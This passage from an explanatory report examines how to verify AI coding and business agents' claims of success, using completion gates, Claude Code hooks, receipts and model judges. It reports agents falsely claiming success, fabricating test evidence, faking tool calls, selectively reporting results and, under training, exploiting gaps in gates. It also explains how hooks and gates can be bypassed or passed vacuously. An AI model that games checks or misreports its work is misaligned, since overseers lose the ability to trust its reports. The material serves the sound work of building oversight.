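Companies that want to check one another's receipts need a common format, but no standard exists yet for receipts of agents' actions. The Acta receipts mentioned earlier come from *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's tracker listed the June version as an individual Internet-Draft, meaning no working group had adopted it. The August version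 expires on 2 March 2027 unless Farley replaces it.

Several similar drafts compete with it. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) lists seven others that define records of agents' actions. Two of these, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), build on SCITT, whose general architecture the IETF has published as RFC 9943. Their extensions for agents are still drafts, and the April version of Emirdag's was set to expire on 15 October 2026.

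The drafts state fairly openly what a receipt can't establish. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt shows that a policy permitted a call, not that the tool ran. Supporting evidence included in a receipt doesn't count as independent confirmation if the same party signs both. Similarly, PCM doesn't treat an agent's own report as proof.

Farley and Sahu both link each receipt to the previous one, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. But removing the most recent receipts leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. If the last test run failed, a company could delete that receipt and present the remaining chain, which would end with an earlier pass. To detect this, an auditor needs a signed count of the receipts, stored somewhere the company can't change it.

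## Completion checks run outside the model

All 10 lies that PCM accepted relied on true records that had gone out of date. A completion check reduces this problem by examining the work itself after the agent has stopped. The harness or another program outside the model then writes the status the user sees, such as "passed" or "failed", instead of copying it from the agent's report.

### How a harness verifies a status

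Someone has to write a success condition before the run starts, and after the agent stops, a program has to check whether the actual state of the work meets it. If the program's result differs from the agent's claim, the result overrides the claim.

The condition might be that all 212 named tests run and pass on the final version of the code. Naming the tests matters because "no test fails" would also hold if the test program found no tests. When the agent stops, the harness copies the finished code to a clean folder, adds the original tests and runs them.

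| Agent's claim | Result of the check | Status the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | 212 passed | Passed |
| "All tests pass" | 209 passed, 3 failed | Failed (the agent claimed otherwise) |
| "Three tests fail" | 209 passed, 3 failed | Failed |
| "All tests pass" | The test program crashed | Unknown |

The agent's claim never changes the status, but recording it lets developers measure how often the agent misreports. PRIME also prevents the model from deciding the conclusion, but it relies on checks recorded during the run, while a completion check tests the final state.

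Many completion checks also keep the run going until the condition holds. This may get more work finished, but a check that requires 212 passing tests also rejects an honest report such as "I could not fix three of the tests". The agent therefore needs a way to stop with the status "failed".

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that provides this exit. An agent attempts a task, a gate accepts or rejects the result, and a budget limits the number of attempts. The run ends as DONE only if the gate accepts the work, and as HALT if the agent uses up its attempts. If the gate can't run, the status is ERROR.

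The gate must be a separate program that doesn't receive the agent's account of its work, and the gate's code must be in files that the agent can't change. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that whenever a job ends as DONE, the log records the gate's acceptance of every step. This holds because the procedure never reads the agent's claim. The proof doesn't establish that those acceptances were correct.

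### What agent software checks by default

Claude Code doesn't test an agent's claim of completion unless someone sets up a check. Users can do this by adding hooks to a settings file. A Stop hook runs when the main agent finishes responding, and it receives the agent's final message. A TaskCompleted hook runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as complete. Either hook could run the 212 tests and block the agent from finishing if any fail. Claude Code then sends the hook's message to the model, and the work continues.

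| What happens to a Stop hook | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| It exits with code 0 and no objection | Ends the run |
| It exits with code 2 | Sends the agent back to work |
| It exits with code 1 and gives no other instruction | Treats this as a fault in the hook and ends the run |
| It can't start, or runs out of time | Ends the run |
| It refuses a ninth time in a row with no tool call in between | Overrides the hook and ends the run |

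Test programs commonly exit with code 1 when a test fails, which falls under the third row. A developer could easily use the test command itself as the hook, and that check would never block anything. The hook has to exit with code 2 when a test fails.

A hook with a mistyped file path also lets the run end. For many other events, developers can set Claude Code to block the action if the hook fails, but that setting has no effect on Stop or TaskCompleted hooks. Anthropic explains that the model can't repair a hook that won't run, so sending it back to work would be pointless. That is sensible, but the user may then see an ordinary ending with no sign that the check failed. Ending the run with the status "unknown" would alert the user without sending the model back to work.

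Some conditions, such as whether the documentation explains a new feature clearly, are hard to test with an ordinary program. For these, Claude Code offers prompt hooks, in which a Claude model decides whether the condition holds. The `/goal` command sets one up for a single session. An experimental kind of hook uses a subagent that can read files before it decides. These hooks are easy to set up, but they bring back the risk that a model misjudges the work.

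Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to add a model judge without letting through more bad work. If the harness accepts work only when both the program and the judge accept it, then

P(both accept bad work) ≤ P(program accepts bad work)

This holds no matter how poor the judge is, because the judge can only add refusals. It may also refuse good work. If acceptance by either the program or the judge were enough, a poor judge could accept work that the program had refused.

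Other agent software also leaves much of the checking to its users. Codex's loop, for example, normally ends when the model stops calling tools. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, Microsoft's Agent Framework can run an agent again if an evaluator rejects its work, but the feature is optional and, as of August 2026, experimental. They also describe an agent harness that DeepSeek published that month. According to its documentation, the agent itself declares the work complete, and DeepSeek has put off adding an independent evaluator.

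GitHub can apply a check when someone tries to merge the agent's code into a shared project. The project's owner can protect a branch so that GitHub blocks new code until certain checks have passed, but the owner has to turn this on and choose the checks. GitHub can count a skipped check as satisfied, so if a project skips its tests for some changes, those changes may be merged untested.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, argue that the final decision belongs on a platform of this kind because hooks run inside software that the agent can influence. A session that never loads a rule still produces code, and the code doesn't show that the rule was missing. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, and they present a design without results from its use. Their point about hooks is sound anyway, but a platform check helps only when work has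 to pass through the platform before it takes effect, so it wouldn't catch an email or a hotel booking that takes effect at once.

### Evidence from checks of the final state

Checks of the final state have exposed many false claims of success. In one test, a developer gave four web tasks to two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, and ran each combination 20 times. The harness compared the final page with a success condition that the agent never saw. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success when the page did not meet the condition. Another five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion, and no agent reported failure in any run.

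In a separate set of 89 runs, a third model logged in to a website, clicked the logout link and then reported a successful login 34 times. A check that only searched the log for a successful login would have accepted those reports. But when the developer ended the session halfway through the login task, an obvious failure, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. One person ran all of these tests on a handful of tasks, so the rates may not apply to other agents or jobs.

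Business software has the same problem. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a guest who asks an agent to request a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out on arrival.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 14 existing models on 507 tasks of this kind, with 20 attempts at each. The tasks involved shops, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and staff support at a consulting firm. Every attempt started from the same records, and a program checked the records afterwards. The grade was

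V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each c is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it does not. One missing, wrong or extra change therefore fails the attempt. The order of the tool calls doesn't matter, so agents can reach the right result in different ways. On 30 tasks, the check also covered the final reply, for example whether the agent had warned the guest that the hotel couldn't guarantee a quiet room.

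Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but every time on only 10.9%. Past success on a task is therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed, so a completion check has to happen on every run.

On average, in 10.3% of a model's failures, the agent changed the records but left them in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. The log of such a run may show only valid calls, so a check that looks only for tool errors would accept the run. These cases made up 27.8% of o3-pro's failures (about 22% of all its attempts) and 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures (less than 1% of its attempts).

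On average, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. Some of these agents continued as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues don't count how many failed attempts ended with a claim of success, so none of these figures is a rate of false reporting.

ThinkingBox can check the records so strictly because its designers created them and know exactly how they should look at the end. A real hotel can't write out the correct final database for every guest's request. It can still check narrower conditions, such as whether the booking the agent says it changed did change, and whether all other guests' bookings stayed the same.

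Even a simple check can go wrong if its condition is imprecise. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-examined 10 announced code fixes on AITRAP, a platform shared by 19 AI agents. They found the promised code in the named file for only six.

The other four fixes did exist. In two cases, the code was in a different file. In another, it was in a file with the right name, but outside the folders that Lei and Lei searched. In the last, the code was in the searched folders, and they could not reproduce their original negative result. A separate check required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement, so a genuine fix made just before the announcement would fail it.

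Lei and Lei present the announcements as an agent's claims about its own work, but disclose that a human author operated the account. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often agents make false claims, though it is better evidence that a useful check has to specify the file, version and expected change in advance.

### How gates pass bad work

When a gate overrides the agent, the gate's mistakes become the official status. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such mistakes in their own catalogue of 69 tasks, which covers legal, financial, clinical and software work. They deliberately damaged finished work that a gate had accepted, then ran the gate again. They found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. Of these, 34 let bad work through and two rejected good work. In the other 11, the gate reported that it could not run when the work was at fault.

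The main flaw was vacuity, meaning that a condition holds when there is nothing to check. In one task, the agent had to correct a set of accounts. The gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category, and an empty set of accounts meets both requirements. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to the case reporters on its list, so an invented citation to any other reporter passed. Gates can avoid many of these errors by first confirming that the expected items are present, as the condition that names all 212 tests does.

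Bhardwaj and colleagues found related errors in seven parts of their system, and only the first row of the table concerns the gates' own conditions.

| Part of the system | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Gates | Empty or incomplete work met the condition |
| Verdicts | Gates classed a faulty file as a failure of the gate, so the agent got no chance to correct it |
| Measurement | 24 tasks dropped out of the evaluation without appearing in any count |
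| Test suite | 14 tests could pass with nothing to check, including three that guarded security |
| Scanner | A tool for finding such tests recognised only one of their two forms |
| Launch settings | Agents started with the wrong settings and did nothing |
| Workspace | An agent saved its work outside the folder that the gate examined |

The paper describes the common pattern as silent and flattering, but the last two errors made agents look worse than they were. In the workspace case, the agent reported "Created and verified", and the gate rejected its unchanged folder four times. The researchers nearly published this as evidence that the company's agent could not do the tasks. The gate correctly rejected the folder, which didn't contain the work, but the researchers' configuration had caused the problem. A status of "failed" therefore doesn't establish that the agent is at fault.

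After the repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged pieces of work in the test set. The researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find the defects, so this mainly showed that they had fixed what those tests could find. They then left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in a new way, removing the content but keeping the structure. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 damaged pieces (23.3%).

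One gate accepted a data-processing agreement that had every required heading but no text beneath them. The team had already fixed this flaw in another gate but hadn't checked similar gates. The 23.3% describes one team's gates and one kind of damage, so it isn't an estimate for other software. The contrast with zero is more informative because it suggests that developers should test a gate with errors they didn't use to design or repair it.

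Retries make an imperfect gate weaker. Suppose an agent keeps producing bad work and the gate has a probability α of wrongly accepting each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the gate accepts at least one of m attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

A check that wrongly passes unfinished work 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, if its errors are independent. A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and the harness should record the number of attempts. In Claude Code, the count of consecutive refusals restarts whenever the model calls a tool, so an agent that keeps working can get many more than eight attempts.

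*Bounded Loops* at least allows users to calculate the maximum number of chances before a run. If a job has several steps, with attempt limits m₁, m₂ and so on, and later failures can send work back for up to R rounds of repair, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Three steps with ten attempts each and two rounds of repair can take at most 90 attempts. This cap limits the cost and the number of times a gate could make a mistake.

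### Evidence the agent cannot write

A completion check is reliable only if the agent can't write the evidence the check uses. The harness therefore has to run the tests itself or, as in PCM, get the results from a program the agent doesn't control.

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that checks each change to a software project before saving it. Models from three families wrote the system's 100,000 lines of code under its own rules, and one agent fabricated evidence along the way. After that, the system accepted only evidence produced by running the tests, so an agent could no longer satisfy the check by writing that they had passed. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls, which is another reason to require such evidence.

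The agent also must not control the check. Nidus applies its rules to changes in those rules and rejects any change that would weaken a rule marked as permanent. In Claude Code, a hook can be defined in a settings file inside the project, and edits to that file normally take effect automatically. If the agent has permission to edit the file, the hook offers little protection. Administrators can instead define hooks in managed settings, and a project's own settings can't turn those hooks off.

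Evidence can come from the wrong source even when nobody is being dishonest. Bhardwaj and colleagues had an installer test that used a simulated computer, which the developers had written to accept every installation. The test kept passing even though many real computers rejected the installation. The researchers call this self-attestation. Confirming that all the expected items are present doesn't catch the problem, because nothing is missing. The check has to get its answer from a source that the party being checked can't influence.

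### Training against a gate

Developers can also use a gate as a grader in training. Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.8-27B whenever ThinkingBox's check accepted the final records, which raised the model's success rate on the benchmark from 51.7% to 60.8%. This is a much better signal than rewarding reports that look successful, because the model gets no reward for a confident claim if the records are wrong.

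Training still reinforces anything that passes the gate, whether or not it completes the task. Suppose a genuine attempt to fix the code passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut that exploits a gap in the gate passes 95% of the time. If each pass earns one point, the average rewards are 0.60 and 0.95. Once the model happens to try the shortcut, training will tend to make it more common, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

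The pass rate can then rise while the work gets worse. If the gate accepts all good work and wrongly accepts a share α of bad work,

pass rate = P(good work) + α × P(bad work)

Suppose that half of the work is good at first and the gate accepts all of it, plus 2% of the bad work (α = 2%), so 51% of attempts pass. Training might lower the share of good work to 45% but teach the model to make errors that the gate accepts 60% of the time. The pass rate would then rise to 78%. Measuring α before training would not reveal this problem, because the model makes different errors afterwards.

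Models can find such gaps without seeing the gate's code, so withholding it offers limited protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed five AI agents the purpose of various tasks and asked for changes that met the literal requirement but defeated its intent. The agents produced 38 changes, which exposed 16 defects in the gates. Because the agents were following instructions, the result doesn't show that training would lead a model to make such changes.

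An agent can adapt to a gate even without training, because each refusal gives it information about what the gate will accept. Gorinevski considers this an advantage of Nidus because refusals guide the model towards the project's requirements without changing its weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the same process could make false acceptances more likely with each attempt, though they haven't measured it. Both effects are plausible, because feedback moves the agent towards what the gate tests, and this improves the work only where the gate's condition matches the user's purpose.

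ThinkingBox leaves relatively little room for shortcuts because it compares the final records with a known correct result. Gates for open-ended work usually check only a few properties, which leaves much more room for shortcuts. Developers who train against such a gate should keep a separate check that they don't use for training or retries. If results improve on the training gate but not on the separate check, the model is probably learning to satisfy the gate instead of doing the task.

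## Claims that no log can settle

Smyth and colleagues used the log of one OverclaimBench run to establish that Claude Fable 5 had left 59 of 100 files unopened before claiming to have "read the full service source". But users also want to know whether a bug is gone, why the agent skipped a file and what might still go wrong, and no log entry records these things. This is the strongest argument for learned honesty, because an honest agent could volunteer such information, including its doubts.

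### Interpretations and reasons

Passing tests may be strong or weak evidence that a bug is fixed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's checks of a connection to an outside service passed because they reused stored responses. The agent had made no live request. The log contained the stored responses, but a reader had to understand the purpose of the checks to see that they did not show whether the connection worked.

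Reasons are harder to check. Suppose the agent in the 40-file run writes, "I skipped nine files because they were irrelevant." The log confirms that it skipped them, and might refute the reason, for example by showing that the agent never saw the files' names. But the log can't confirm the reason, because an agent that judged the files irrelevant and one that stopped early could leave identical logs.

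Honesty training only partly solves this. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, cites evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, even when it has no incentive to deceive. An agent could therefore be sincere but wrong about why it skipped the files. A claim about the files themselves, such as "the nine files contain only sample data", is more useful because the user can open them and check.

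### Emphasis and misleading combinations

An agent can include every relevant fact and still give the wrong impression. For example, it could describe the same run as "209 tests passed, with three minor failures" or as "Three payment tests failed".

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured how a goal affects such choices. It gave 12 models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about something such as a financial product, and asked for a summary to help someone decide. Some instructions were neutral, while others came from an institution that wanted more people to sign up. The models included about 99% of the facts either way. With the sign-up goal, however, they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, by about 11 percentage points across all such pairs. They also used more favourable wording, such as calling a maximum cost "just $8,900".

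Agents reporting on their own work don't usually have such instructions, so the effect may be smaller. But a checker that only looked for each fact would have missed the effect almost entirely.

True sentences can also mislead in combination. Suppose the agent writes, "You asked me to review 40 files. I found no security problems." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the agent read all 40. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the term paltering for literally true statements intended to mislead. Checking each sentence separately can't catch this, because the checker would have to work out what a reader would conclude from the whole report and compare that with the log.

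### What reports leave out

Some omissions are clearly serious. *Beyond fabrication* describes research agents that ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) were more forthcoming. Reviewers found no sign of hidden experiments, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead.

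It is much harder to define how much a report should include. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much reports left out in their 5,851 developer sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. They matched each claim in the final message to at most one action in the log and calculated

omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim / all actions)

The average was 0.906, so reports referred to about one action in eleven.

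A report that mentions few of the agent's actions isn't in itself dishonest, because a summary has to select. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. With those numbers, omission can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. In the 40-file run, the agent could write, "I opened 31 of the 40 files, and 3 of the 212 tests failed." This is a good report, but the measure counts it as referring to at most two of the 32 actions, for an omission score of 0.94.

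Their second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. The reader was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which listed the actions that the report implied, sorted into six broad types such as reading files and running commands. The average F1 score was 0.202, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log. F1 also takes wrong entries into account, so it isn't quite the same as a share. If the list contains no wrong entries and covers a share r of the actions,

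F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

and a score of 0.2 means that the reader recovered only one action in nine.

Neither measure reflects whether the missing actions mattered. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what matters. They had a model write 4,799 questions about the failures, decisions, remaining risks and other aspects of 37 coding tasks, then tested how well a model could answer them from different material.

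| What the reader saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could supply information that they had left out of their reports. In one run, an agent found that changing a password could, under certain conditions, cause a server error on the user's other device instead of logging it out, but its reports never explained this. Even on questions that two models both rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions, the reports scored only 55.3%. Some questions probably reward details that few users need, such as exact file names, so 100% is not the right target for a report.

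In more than half of the gaps, the report mentioned the subject but gave too little detail to answer the question. Adding more brief mentions made no measurable difference. A rule that only required agents to mention every important event would therefore be easy to satisfy and would probably achieve little.

### A second model as judge

Developers often compare free text with a log by having a second model read both and decide whether the log supports each claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 for claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They then compared its verdicts on 99 claims with those of a human coder who had not seen the model's verdicts.

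| Human coder's verdict | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims the coder found unsupported. These made up more than half of the 66 claims it accepted, so its approval was poor evidence that a claim had support. One claim the coder rejected, "All tests pass", came from a session in which the agent had searched the text of the test files but never run them. A judge could easily mistake related activity like this for support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, which is probably too low.

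Stronger judges with better records can be much more accurate. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) took 50 claims from a research agent's report and altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had the agent's well-organised records, compared with 0.268 when it had only the report. This was a favourable test because the records contained the true results.

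The judge had more trouble with an omission. All three audits of another agent's records missed that its report had dropped a warning. The agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, which can make results look too good. The evidence was in the records, but they were less organised and it was scattered across separate experiments.

Logs also help detect selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that a model given only a finished research paper was close to chance at detecting problems such as picking the best results after the experiments were run. Its accuracy improved greatly when it was also given the logs and code.

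How the judge reads the log also affects its leniency. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, a judge that assessed each run as a whole was too lenient about as often as it was too strict. Another judge, which assessed each step separately, gave an average score of 0.83, while humans gave 0.70. Developers should therefore test a judge on their own agents' reports, and separately count the unsupported claims it accepts and the supported claims it rejects. PRIME's results with model-supplied evidence showed that adding a gate doesn't remove the problem.

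### Linking claims to evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, try to make free text easier to check by showing the evidence behind each claim. Their system, LEDGER, runs alongside a coding agent and builds a graph of its work:

1. An ordinary program copies the session's messages, tool calls and results into records.
2. A second model groups these into pieces of evidence, such as a command and its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting, editing or testing.
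3. The model adds labelled links between them. One link might show that a command *produces* a file, another that a test result *supports* a claim.

A reader can start from a claim, follow the links back to the evidence and open the original records.

In one example, an agent added a function to the network-analysis library NetworkX to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. In its final status, the agent reported one passing test run. The graph showed that an earlier run had tested the order of the points, and that the agent had later added and tested a safeguard for missing points. These details help a reader judge whether the function works because they show what the tests covered.

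However, each *supports* link is a model's judgement. A lenient model could link "all tests pass" to a text search just as easily as a lenient judge could accept the claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. *Soei* (2026) describes a similar graph in which every inferred link has a confidence value and the identifiers of the events behind it. If the confidence values are reliable, readers could check the least certain links first.

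Kim and colleagues present two case studies but don't measure how accurate the links are or whether the links help readers find more errors. LEDGER also helps less with omissions, because a reader who starts from the agent's claims has no reason to look for one the agent left out.

### What readers have time to check

Defenders of enforcement can reply that it is enough for software to help the reader settle a claim. The simplest way is to show the log beside the report. This makes the evidence available, but the terminal output in Xu and colleagues' study was about four times as long as the reports, and the reader that benefited from it was a model that read everything.

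People benefit less reliably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an improved display of an agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

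Showing readers less material may help them check an agent's answer. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that shows only the web pages that contributed to the answer, which reduced the material by 54.3%. In a study with 14 participants, the tool made checking more efficient. But its selection is imperfect, and readers can't easily tell when it has left out a page they needed.

Software could also list the actions that a report doesn't mention. For a session with 59 actions and a report with four claims, that list would have at least 55 entries, and few users would read it. A list of planned steps that the agent never carried out would be much shorter, since the median plan had six steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The shorter list would address this distortion too, but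 the two researchers could recover a plan in fewer than half of the sessions.

Another option is to have a model choose which omissions to show. Sun and colleagues tested this on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. Eight models received only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. The best average score for matching the decision was about 0.52 out of 1. Three of the models, given the original records, found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest, where readers would most need automatic selection.

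A required field for work the agent didn't do is easier to read, and the harness can fill in some of it from the log. When the agent has to fill it in, requiring the field doesn't ensure that the entry is adequate. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of research agents, 128 of 135 submissions had inadequate versions of required files or records, such as a log of attempted work.

Xu and colleagues tested whether asking for particular kinds of information helps. Adding a summary of the information reports usually lacked raised the average score from 51.2% to 68.6%, but the summary was typically about 5,700 characters long, or roughly two pages. When they rewrote the reports without making them longer, targeting those gaps worked no better than an ordinary rewrite, and both raised the score by about eight percentage points. The rewriting model had the full record of the run, so agents can evidently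 write more informative reports of the same length. But much of the benefit of extra fields may come from giving people more to read.

Finally, developers can limit what agents may assert. A harness could forbid "the bug is fixed" and allow only "the 212 tests passed". As with typed fields, this leaves out the agent's own judgement, and readers may still conclude that the bug is fixed.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They still failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at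 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They readily noticed defects when a check failed and a comment explained the problem. An honest agent could give a similar warning when every check passes. One task, for example, was to add up a customer's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. If the agent knew it hadn't tested refunds, it could say so in one sentence, and the user would know where to look. A harness could require that sentence only if someone had already thought to ask about refunds.
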